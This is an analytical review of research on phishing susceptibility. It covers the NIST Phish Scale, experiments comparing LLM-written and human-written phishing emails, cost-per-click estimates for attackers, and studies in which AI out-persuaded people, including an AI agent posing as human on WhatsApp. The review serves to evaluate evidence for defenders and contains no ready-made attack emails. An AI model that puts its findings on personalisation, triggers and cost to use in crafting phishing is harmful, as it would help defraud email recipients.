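When the click rate on phishing tests jumps from 9% to 44%, a security officer needs to know whether staff have become careless or the email was harder to detect. *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) proposed a rating for this purpose. It combines the number of cues in the email, such as spelling mistakes or an odd address, with "premise alignment", NIST's term for how well the story fits the recipients' situation. An email with few cues and strong alignment is the hardest to detect.

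The version that Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, set out has 23 kinds of cue. Up to 8 cues count as "few", 9 to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many". To rate alignment, someone who knows the staff gives the email five scores, each 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and calculates

alignment = *process* + *relevance* + *events* + *concern* − *training*.

*Process* is how closely the email imitates a workplace routine. *Relevance* is how much it bears on the recipients' work, and *events* is how well it matches what is going on at the time. *Concern* is how much it makes people worry about not clicking. *Training* covers lessons or warnings that would help recipients recognise the email. The total can range from −8 to 32. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

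Steves and colleagues applied the simpler 2019 version, which had no numerical alignment score, to seven NIST exercises.

| Email | Recipients | Cues | Alignment | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice from the director | about 70 | 7 | High | 49.3% |
| Warning about web use | about 70 | 14 | High | 43.8% |
| Unpaid invoice | 73 | 8 | High | 20.5% |
| Missed voice message | 69 | 11 | Medium | 11.6% |
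| Valentine's card | about 5,000 | 13 | Low | 11.0% |
| Order confirmation | 66 | 18 | Medium | 9.1% |
| Security-token alert | about 5,000 | 12 | Medium | 8.7% |

The three emails with high alignment have the three highest click rates. Among the rest, alignment makes no visible difference, since the one email with low alignment was clicked more than two of the three with medium alignment. These click rates also don't independently test the scale, because Steves and colleagues used them to decide where "few" cues ended and "some" began. They say the scale needs validating on more emails.

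A bigger problem with using the table to argue that fit matters more than triggers is that the two most-clicked emails also used strong triggers. The top email appeared to come from the head of the institute, and the second threatened disciplinary action and told people to act immediately. Steves and colleagues counted the director's authority and the severity of the threat among their reasons for rating alignment high. The unpaid invoice fitted the unit well but involved no boss and no punishment, and it got less than half as many clicks as either. The table could therefore equally well illustrate that fit with a strong trigger beats fit alone. One email of each kind, sent to about 70 people in different years, is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

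The later version has the same overlap. Urgency, threats and posing as an authority all count as cues, which make an email easier to detect, but worry about not clicking adds to alignment, which makes it harder. For example, an invented email might have 10 cues and score 6 for process, 6 for relevance, 2 for events, 4 for concern and 4 for training. The training score is subtracted, so alignment is 14, or medium, and the email is rated "moderately difficult". Adding a serious threat brings the cues to 11, which is still "some", but if it also raises concern from 4 to 8, alignment reaches 18 and the rating becomes "very difficult". A researcher who uses the scale to measure fit will therefore attribute part of fear's effect to fit.

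### Adding detail with an LLM

An LLM makes tailoring easy, since it can work any fact about the recipient into a story. In a disclosed survey of 180 workers that ended in May 2025, Francia and colleagues tested how much each additional layer of facts helped. GPT-4o wrote eight emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. Workers chose a response to each email and rated how convincing it was from 0 to 100. The model failed to return four emails, which left 1,436 ratings.

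| Level | Facts available to the model | Average convincingness | Chose "open the link" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

With each additional level of tailoring, convincingness rose by an average of 2.40 points (95% interval 1.29 to 3.51) and the odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28%. The increases were uneven, and only the fourth level differed clearly from the first in how many people chose to open the link. The total gain in convincingness was 7.6 points, a modest effect at about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation.

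Among responses other than opening the link, more detail also lowered the share of workers who said they would report the email, from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, and raised the share who said they would simply delete it, from 14% to 20%. This would matter in a real workplace, because deleting an email doesn't alert anyone else to the threat.

All of these results are stated intentions, not clicks. A field experiment that sent LLM-written emails to about 7,700 people did measure clicks. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported the survey's intentions as clicks in *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* (2026), which said that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times more likely to get a click than messages from a generic organisation. That number seems to be the odds ratio of 2.29 between the fourth level and the first. For the comparison KSL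 described, the survey's figures are 47.3% and 31.0%, a ratio of about 1.5.

The workers' written explanations show that a detailed email can still fit its recipient badly. Of their 329 comments on whether an email was relevant to them, two thirds were favourable, and the rest were mostly complaints about wrong or vague details. One email asked a worker to bring lesson plans, which that worker never writes, and another mentioned an events team that the workplace didn't have. Of 62 comments on the use of email rather than another channel, 58 were unfavourable, often because the worker would have expected a call or a Microsoft Teams message. The facts given to the model did not cover how the workplace communicated.

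Francia and colleagues conclude that personalisation works through fit rather than the number of details. That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment varied the amount of detail, not its accuracy. The evidence that wrong details backfire comes from what people wrote, and no comparison shows how much a wrong detail reduces the number who would open the link. Models newer than GPT-4o may also make fewer such mistakes.

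The comments on urgency are the survey's most direct evidence about a trigger. Of 82 mentions, 43 (52.4%) were favourable and 39 (47.6%) unfavourable. A deadline made the email seem real to some workers, while others became suspicious as soon as they noticed pressure. This nearly even split is what one would expect if urgency helps with some readers and hurts with others, leaving little overall effect.

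However, this is weak evidence against urgency. With only 82 mentions, the true favourable share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 63%. The researchers also asked every worker for both faults and merits, which pulls the share towards 50%, although comments on gifts and other benefits were still 75.8% favourable. On the trigger view, moreover, urgency works before people stop to think, so they may not know that it influenced them. To test that, Francia and colleagues would have had to add deadlines to some emails at random, but they let the model choose the triggers.

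### Fit and triggers together

Supporters of triggers can reasonably reply that a trigger needs a believable story to work. A deadline hurries only people who believe it applies to them, and an order carries weight only if it comes from someone they answer to. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from an invented colonel. The email went out at the end of the semester, and Sommestad and Karlzén quote its senders as saying that the timing was key. Cadets are also used to obeying colonels. Both the timing and the colonel's rank probably contributed to the 80%, but we can't tell from this test how much each mattered.

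Curiosity and fit are just as hard to separate. *Spear Phishing Attacks*, a blog post, summarises a field experiment in which more than 1,200 students received a link to party pictures from a made-up sender. Of those who got it by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% on Facebook. That difference supports the case for fit, since people would expect party pictures on Facebook, although spam filters or reading habits could also explain some of it. Yet when the researchers asked why people had clicked, the most common answer was curiosity (34%), ahead of the message fitting their expectations (27%). The two answers are compatible, because in Loewenstein's theory people are curious about gaps in what they want to know, and a student who had just been to a party would have such a gap.

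Researchers have to vary both fit and triggers in the same experiment to find out how they combine. The invented click rates below show what three possible results would look like.

| If this is true | Poor fit, no deadline | Poor fit, deadline | Good fit, no deadline | Good fit, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline helps in any story | 3% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| A deadline adds nothing or gives the message away | 3% | 1% | 15% | 15% |
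| A deadline helps only when the story fits | 3% | 3% | 15% | 25% |

Most of the studies above show that fit matters, but that finding can't distinguish between the rows, because fit matters a great deal in all of them. Sommestad and Karlzén found that few studies had explicitly examined how the message, the recipient and the situation interact. Of the 140 statistical tests in their review, 116 concerned characteristics of the recipient, and most of those were not significant. In their working paper *Anatomy of Phishing Tactics and Susceptibility*, Bera, Lee and Kim examine whether context changes how strongly a tactic works.

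With the rates in the last row, the experiment would need only about 290 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the deadline adds 10 points more in the fitting story than in the other. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about four times as many. The harder part is varying fit without also changing the quality of the story. One solution is to write one story about invoices and one about laboratory supplies, and send both to accountants and to chemists, with and without a deadline. Each story would then fit one profession and not the other, so a difference in writing quality couldn't be mistaken for a difference in fit.

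## Whether AI makes messages more effective or only cheaper

An LLM can write an individually tailored email to every accountant and chemist at a university in a couple of days, a job that would take one person months. People disagree about whether AI also makes messages more effective. On one view, AI writes about as well as an ordinary competent person, so its messages get the same compliance, and it only changes how many a fraudster, a charity or a shop can send. On the other view, AI-written messages now get more compliance than those written by people, including trained people with money at stake.

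If AI only makes messages cheaper to produce, an AI and a human who tell the same story using the same facts about the reader should get about the same number of clicks. If AI also makes messages more effective, its version should get more. Few studies keep both the story and the facts the same, so it matters a good deal what else differed between the messages.

### Early tests with about 25 people per group

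Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, compared GPT-4 with the V-Triad, a set of rules for writing phishing emails by hand. Arun Vishwanath, one of the paper's authors, drew the rules up from real scams. They ask for three things:

- Credibility: the email looks genuine, for instance because it carries a familiar brand and has no spelling mistakes.
- Compatibility: it makes sense for this person to receive it now, which is close to what this report calls fit.
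- Customizability: the email behaves as the reader expects, down to details such as an unsubscribe link.

The researchers recruited 112 people around a university, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly sent each of them one of four emails offering something from a coffee chain.

| Email | Clicked, of everyone | Clicked, of "active" people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam email | 19% | 28% |
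| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad together | 43% | 81% |

The second column covers only people counted as active, meaning those who clicked or later answered a survey. It includes everyone who clicked but leaves out anyone who read the email, ignored it and skipped the survey, so its click rates are too high. Heiding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 and the V-Triad together did as well as the V-Triad alone or better, but only the second column supports that.

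The V-Triad beat GPT-4 working alone by 39 points. But everyone in a group received the same email text, and the V-Triad email named the readers' university while GPT-4's did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from the missing name rather than the quality of GPT-4's writing. The researchers fixed this omission in the combined version by wording their request to GPT-4 more carefully.

A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people. An automated tool looked up each person online, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the AI emails. The control email, an old scam that the researchers had edited until mail programs accepted it, got clicks from 12% of its group. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for AI alone, and 56% for AI with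 a human checking its work.

The claim that AI matches human experts rests on a comparison of only 50 people. Emails written by AI alone got clicks from 14 of 26 people, and the experts' emails got clicks from 13 of 24, about 54% in each group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from AI doing 28 points worse to 27 points better. The AI emails clearly beat the control email, by 42 points with an interval from about 20 to 65, and the researchers had planned the study to detect an effect that large. Showing that two kinds of email work equally well requires many more people, about 770 per group to narrow the margin to 5 points either way.

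The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote one email about interdisciplinary research posts for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person from what the tool had found. So AI emails that used personal facts performed as well as human emails that used hardly any. In the survey afterwards, about 40% of respondents in the AI groups said the personal content had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

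The success rate of fully automated emails rose from 30% in the first study to 54% in the second, which Heiding and colleagues describe as a significant improvement in AI's ability to deceive. But the second study also dropped the gift card, gave the AI a research tool, and used different participants, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from a better model.

### Two writers, three stories

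*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger and better matched comparison at a university in Texas. The researchers gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for three emails: a message from the reader's supervisor about professional development, an offer of glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and a job offer. They then lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. The university's security team sent the six versions to 9,129 employees. All the rates below are shares of recipients.

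| Story | Clicked: professional | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: professional | Entered data: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Overall, the click rate for GPT-4's emails was 1.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 2.5. Bethany and colleagues' test statistic of 1.84 is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance, although they mark the difference as significant. GPT-4 had a clear lead only on the eclipse email, and a single lucky phrase could have produced that lead because each story had only one pair of texts.

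The email's story mattered far more than its writer. The supervisor's request got more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whoever wrote it. Both writers' emails came from internal addresses. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and they gave the internal address as their main reason for trusting the email (4.77 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for its urgency).

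This is good evidence for the first view as far as wording goes. It doesn't test everything a professional can do, because the researchers fixed the stories and then edited the professional's emails to be more like GPT-4's. A professional who could choose the story might have thought of a better one. GPT-4 had done much worse than the V-Triad but did as well as a professional here. The most likely reason is that both writers had the same sender and story this time. Bethany and colleagues mention a test in which emails by an older model, GPT-3, deceived people less often than human-written ones.

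### Personalised emails to 7,741 employees

Neither of these designs shows what happens when an LLM personalises emails for thousands of people. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, as part of compulsory phishing training for the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. Small LLMs running on the researchers' own hardware summarised this information and wrote personalised emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote to another 100, chosen at random, using the same kind of information and the same invented senders. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a human.

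| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Rate in the paper | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The paper's 10.0% rate is a share of emails sent, while its other three rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the 10.0% becomes 10.4%. That difference is small, but the choice of denominator would matter more for the generic LLM emails, because a fifth of them never arrived.

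Czybik and colleagues report that LLM personalisation almost triples the click rate, increasing it 2.74 times. That ratio compares the click rate for all personalised emails (10.8% of those delivered) with the rate for all generic ones (3.9%), so it includes the 24 clicks on the human writer's emails. Without them, the ratio is about 2.6.

A larger problem is that everyone who got a personalised email had a public profile, while most of those who got a generic one did not. Someone with a staff page and a list of publications may read more email from strangers, or may have an account that is still in use. Czybik and colleagues foresaw this and sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public profiles. Their detailed results allow a fairer comparison. The rates below are again shares of delivered emails.

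| Email | People with public information | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by LLM | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | none sent |
| Generic, by LLM | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, by a human | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Among people with public information, personalisation raised the click rate from 5.8% for the two generic emails combined to 10.4%, about 1.8 times as high (95% interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5). The personalised rate was only about 1.5 times that of the LLM's own generic email. Personalisation by an LLM probably does work, but "almost triples" overstates the effect.

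Even the fairer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the emails also differed in subject. The personalised emails mostly concerned academic life, such as conferences and collaborations. The generic email written by a human was a password reset resembling ones that staff had seen in earlier training, and the LLM's was a survey about internal communication. A conference invitation with no personal details might have done nearly as well as the personalised emails, but the researchers didn't send one. Personalisation made little difference among people with the longest public profiles (6.3%, against 5.5% for the generic emails).

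All these rates are probably lower than they would be in a real attack, because the university had told staff that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious. On the other hand, its spam filter let every email through. In a separate check of 3,949 of the emails, the filter flagged only one.

The human writer did far better than the LLM, at 24.2% against 10.4%, a difference of about 14 points (interval 5 to 22). Both had the same information and senders to work with. This result contradicts the second view for these models and this task. But one expert wrote all 100 emails, so the result doesn't show how well people in general would do.

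### What a message costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 emails, or three cents each. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email for commercial models. Doing the same research and writing by hand for four people took them 34 minutes per person. The expert in Braunschweig took five minutes to research and two to write each email.

How much AI saves depends on what it replaces. Once someone has written a generic email, sending it to a thousand more people costs almost nothing, so AI can hardly make it cheaper. The rough calculation below uses the clicks from Braunschweig and some assumptions from Heiding and colleagues' second study: an average American wage of $34.55 an hour, 15 minutes to prepare a generic email, and one cent to send each email.

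| Email | Writing | Sending | Clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a human | $9 | $22 | 79 | $0.38 |
| Personalised by LLM | $99 | $33 | 330 | $0.40 |
| Personalised by a human | $403 | $1 | 24 | $17 |

On these figures, a click on a personalised email used to cost about forty times as much as a click on a mass email, and with the LLM it costs about the same. This helps an attacker who wants clicks from anyone only a little, but it helps one who wants to get into a particular university a lot, because the university has a limited number of addresses and personalised emails get more clicks from the same list.

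Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They count 30 minutes of a human expert's time for each recipient, although the email they tested went to a whole group. Half an hour spread over the 24 people who received it is 75 seconds each, or about 72 cents at the same wage. They estimate that the AI email costs about 63 cents per recipient, mostly for a minute of human time. When the targets have a lot in common, one good email by a human can therefore cost about as much per person as automation. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working for large and varied groups.

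Their estimate also depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to a payment. They had no fraud data on this, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. After they add the $16,120 cost of building the tool, the AI attack breaks even at about 2,900 targets with the highest conversion rate and 54,000 with the lowest.

For some criminals, AI isn't cheaper than human labour. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams. In these scams, workers, many of them trafficked, befriend victims online for weeks before steering them towards fake investments. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024, when the researchers began asking about AI, reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft replies. None reported an LLM running a whole scam.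 Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the model.

### Conversations in which AI beat people

The evidence that AI gets more compliance than people do comes mostly from live conversations. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding.

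Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). These rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so the scores of people who took the quiz alone are a useful baseline.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
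|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Measured from that baseline, Claude moved people's answers between one and a half and two times as far as the paid humans did. Its lead started at about 13 points on the first question but fell by about a point per question, to roughly 4 by the tenth. Participants seem to have learned to distrust Claude. After they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

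Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which got 62.6% compliance, compared with 59.3% for humans on the same types of question. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, but DeepSeek did better than humans when arguing for wrong answers. The human figures came from the first experiment, so chance differences between the two sets of participants could have hidden or created a small gap.

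Participants have little at stake when they answer a quiz question. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 people in Britain a real £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding how much to donate, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a chatbot on an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, and they earned £140 an hour, with prizes for the best.

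Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence has an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the strongest evidence for the second view, since it compares a recent model with professional canvassers and measures an action that costs people money.

The size of the advantage depends on what counts as compliance. If compliance means giving anything at all, Claude's success rate was only 6.0 percentage points higher than the canvassers'. Most of its lead came from donors giving more. People either click a phishing link or they don't, so the 6-point figure is probably the better guide to what a similar advantage would mean for phishing. The donors were also spending a bonus they had just received, and the canvassers were typing, although canvassers usually talk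 to people. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect of either kind of conversation.

Gressel and colleagues ran the test that most resembles fraud. For a week, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 participants (46%), and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%).

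The difference comes down to six people, and how convincing it is depends on whether the 4 people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, which the percentages don't show. If all 4 did, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 32 times. If none of them did, chance would produce one about once in 6 times. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app. Gressel and colleagues also point out that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed than university staff do.

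### Why AI may do better in conversation than in email

AI at best matched good human writers in the phishing tests, but it beat them in the conversations. Only some of the conversations used newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the phishing emails that matched those of human experts in 2024, and it also beat paid humans in the quiz.

Speed is a likelier explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters in other experiments, on political opinions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. AI changed opinions by 4.1 points more than debaters who had trained against it. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, the lead disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the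 experiments, the number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

The quiz fits this explanation, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. If speed is the main advantage, the two views differ less than they seem to, because an AI that writes quickly can say much more in a conversation, which makes it more effective. Speed helps much less with email, since a human can spend an hour on one if necessary and the reader sees only the finished text.

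This argument has two gaps. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't slow the AI down in the donation experiment, so speed may not explain the donations. They also cite earlier research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. And the AI agent in the romance-scam study wrote short messages with deliberate delays, yet it still did better than the humans it was compared with. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Patience may have helped it more than speed did. Patience, like speed, is easy for a machine to maintain, but a person with other work to do may run short of it.

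### Training a model on clicks

An AI could also gain an advantage by learning from results. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained an LLM on Meta's records of how well past ads had performed, then tested it in the tool that suggests ad text to Facebook advertisers. Advertisers who got the new model had significantly higher click-through rates, meaning a larger share of the people who saw their ads clicked on them.

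This comparison of advertisers using different versions of an AI tool shows that feedback from clicks can make an AI's messages more effective, at least in advertising. It doesn't show whether the new model writes better than a human copywriter. Advertisers with the new model also created about three more text variations each, though not significantly more ads. Having more variations to choose from may have raised clicks even if the average one was no better.

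Phishing gangs also see which of their messages succeed. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that could learn from such results, but they did not measure whether learning improved its emails. A gang would have far less data than Meta to learn from, and each change in spam filters or staff training would make some of that data outdated.

### How far newer models may differ

The phishing studies tested models that are now old. The first Heiding study and the one in Texas used GPT-4, and the second Heiding study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The personalised emails in Braunschweig came from models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which was small even when they were new. Czybik and colleagues chose them because an attacker might want to avoid commercial services and because the university required privacy. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT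 summarised people's public information better than the small models. A current model is therefore more likely to exceed the 10.4% click rate than to fall short of it.

There is no good reason to treat the human's 24.2% as an upper bound for more advanced models, as Czybik and colleagues do. The human had seven minutes per email, and a model that can read more about each person and compare several drafts might well do better. The donation experiment shows that an AI can beat professionals at their own job, but it does not show that an AI would do so in a single email.

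Newer models may improve at different rates on different tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 came out within a few months of each other, but only Claude clearly beat paid humans overall. The 2026 experiments tested several more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but only in conversations.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a current model and several good human writers the same information, senders and choice of stories, then counting clicks. If 24% of people clicked on the human-written emails and 30% on the model's, the researchers would need about 860 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At seven minutes per email, the human writers would need about 100 hours in total.

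## Whether one trigger reliably beats another

If the trigger view is right, a single ranking of the four triggers should hold for students and accountants alike, but if fit matters more, the ranking should change with the story. Several studies have compared triggers directly, with conflicting results.

The studies disagree most about authority. It lowered compliance in the field experiment by Wright and colleagues. In the laboratory, *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) found it the most convincing of three techniques. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen, 2025) reports that authority works but urgency works better. *Quantifying Persuasion* (Lawall, 2025) analysed 300 phishing samples and found that authority helped predict which ones succeeded, but scarcity, the most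 common technique, did not.

In the table, a dash means that the study did not test the trigger separately.

| Study | People and setting | Outcome | Urgency or scarcity | Authority | Fear | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 2,624 US students, field experiment | Entered login details | Raised | Lowered | – | – |
| Butavicius and colleagues | 121 Australian students, laboratory | Rated the link safe | Below authority | Highest, but not clearly above no technique | – | – |
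| Williams and colleagues | About 62,000 UK public-sector staff, simulated phishing | Clicked | Raised | Raised more | – | – |
| *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | Over 1,300 staff of 20 companies, simulated phishing | Any unsafe action | No clear effect | No clear effect | Raised slightly | Raised slightly |
| Bukhsh and colleagues | 164 people in Pakistan, questionnaire | Took phishing for genuine | Raised by 16.6 points | Raised by 6.4 points | Lowered by 4.2 points | – |
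| Lawall | 300 phishing samples | Success of the attack | No significant effect | Raised | – | – |
| Omer and Pöhn | 12 people in Munich, laboratory | Said they would respond | – | 13.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

Fear has only three entries and curiosity two, so most of what researchers know about ranking triggers concerns urgency and authority.

### Authority in the field and in the laboratory

Wright and colleagues sent each student an email leading to a fake university web page, and counted how many entered their login details. According to the summary by Hydari and colleagues, liking, scarcity, social proof and reciprocity each raised that number, and liking raised it most. Consistency had no effect, and authority significantly lowered compliance.

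Wright and colleagues explain the pattern by how much choice a technique seems to leave the reader. People resist an order because it leaves them little choice, while a limited offer or a friendly request lets them feel that they are deciding for themselves. Wright and colleagues also found that techniques relying on an invented shared past were less effective. This could explain the result for consistency, since students know whether they ever made the commitment an email mentions. This second explanation is close to the fit view, because the technique fails when its story is false for the reader.

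Random assignment makes this the best evidence on authority, but the result may not apply to authority in general. The email already claimed to concern a university service, so even the versions without the authority technique probably seemed somewhat official. Emails that used authority also used two or three of the other techniques on average, and adding authority may have made an already pushy message look fraudulent. Comparing the authority-only email with the plain one would test authority's effect more directly, but each of those versions went to only about 41 students.

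The experiment also doesn't show which of the techniques that worked was more effective. Sommestad and Karlzén quote its compliance rates as 10.3% for liking and 9.1% for scarcity. If each rate covers the half of the students whose email contained that technique, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 2.8 percentage points, which includes zero.

Butavicius and colleagues ran their laboratory study partly because authority had come last in a field experiment by Wright and colleagues but first in another. Students rated from 1 to 5 whether it was okay to click the link in each of 12 emails. Emails that used authority scored 0.32 points higher than those that used scarcity and 0.33 higher than those that used social proof. But they scored only 0.20 higher than emails with no technique, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.42.

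The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The laboratory study's 12 emails included four generic phishing emails, and of these the students rated the one with no technique safest. Adding authority to a generic phishing email may therefore have made it less convincing in the laboratory too. The studies still disagree about whether authority beats scarcity, but the laboratory study had only one email for each combination of technique and email type, so a single well-written email could account for its result.

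Neither study tested fear or curiosity. The smaller factorial experiment that Hydari and colleagues describe, with 474 students, comes somewhat closer to doing so. Pleasant emails and uncertain-sounding ones got more clicks, while emotional arousal made no significant difference. Uncertainty is part of curiosity, and fear is both unpleasant and arousing, so the result weakly suggests that curiosity works better than fear. However, an email can sound uncertain without making anyone curious.

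### What the meta-analysis can rank

Sommestad and Karlzén also compared pairs of measurements in which one condition changed and the rest stayed roughly the same. In eight such pairs, covering 8,478 people, an established deceptive tactic multiplied susceptibility by 2.6 (interval 1.8 to 3.7). This supports the claim that persuasive wording matters, but it doesn't show which wording is best, because the figure pools different tactics and only two studies had tested such tactics explicitly. They give authority and urgency as examples of tactics that make a difference, although they also report the negative result for authority.

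Changing the scam's story made a larger difference. Across 39 pairs, the more successful story deceived 5.9 times as many people as the less successful one (interval 4.3 to 7.9). Some stories differed far more, such as the course-registration and credit-card emails.

The 5.9 and the 2.6 are not quite comparable. Sommestad and Karlzén decided which story was "better" after seeing the results, so the ratio for stories could never fall below 1, while the ratio for a tactic could. But luck alone would not produce a ratio near 5.9, so stories do differ a great deal in how well they work. The pairs averaged about 900 people, and if researchers sent two equally good emails to 450 people each, at the review's average rate of 21%, the luckier email would do only about 1.1 times as well. The 5.9 doesn't measure fit, because a story also includes a sender, a request and often a trigger.

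### Thirty-one emails at work

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, published in October 2025, is the only study in the table that covers all four triggers and records what people did. Its researchers labelled 31 email templates by the cues they contained. Employees clicked, downloaded a file or submitted data in response to 5.1% of the emails.

The correlations between cues and unsafe actions were tiny, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Curiosity correlated at 0.024 and fear at 0.020, while urgency and authority had no meaningful relationship with unsafe actions. An appeal to the reader's helpfulness (0.070) and an apparent sender inside the company (0.060) correlated more strongly than any of these four cues.

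These correlations can be converted to approximate percentages because the paper lists each template's success rate and how many of the 30 employee groups received it. Emails with a curiosity cue led to an unsafe action 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.2% for emails without one. For fear, the figures were 5.6% and 4.7%. Urgency and authority each changed the rate by less than half a percentage point.

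Even the small advantages of curiosity and fear may be due to chance. The paper reports p-values of 0.005 and 0.018 for them, but these were calculated as if each of more than 13,000 emails were separate evidence about wording, when there were only 31 templates. The templates' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points even when the 36% template is left out. Two random groups of templates would often differ by a point or more, which is as large as the advantage of curiosity or fear.

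The ranking depends heavily on the 36% template, which imitated a notification from a project-tracking tool and went to only two groups. Without that template, emails with a fear cue lead the others by 0.4 points instead of 1.0.

The four most successful templates all appealed to helpfulness and imitated ordinary office business, such as signing a document or updating personal details. Supporters of the fit view would expect that. But two other templates that appealed to helpfulness got only 2.6% and 0.8%, so helpfulness isn't a reliable trigger either.

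### Urgency in Pakistan

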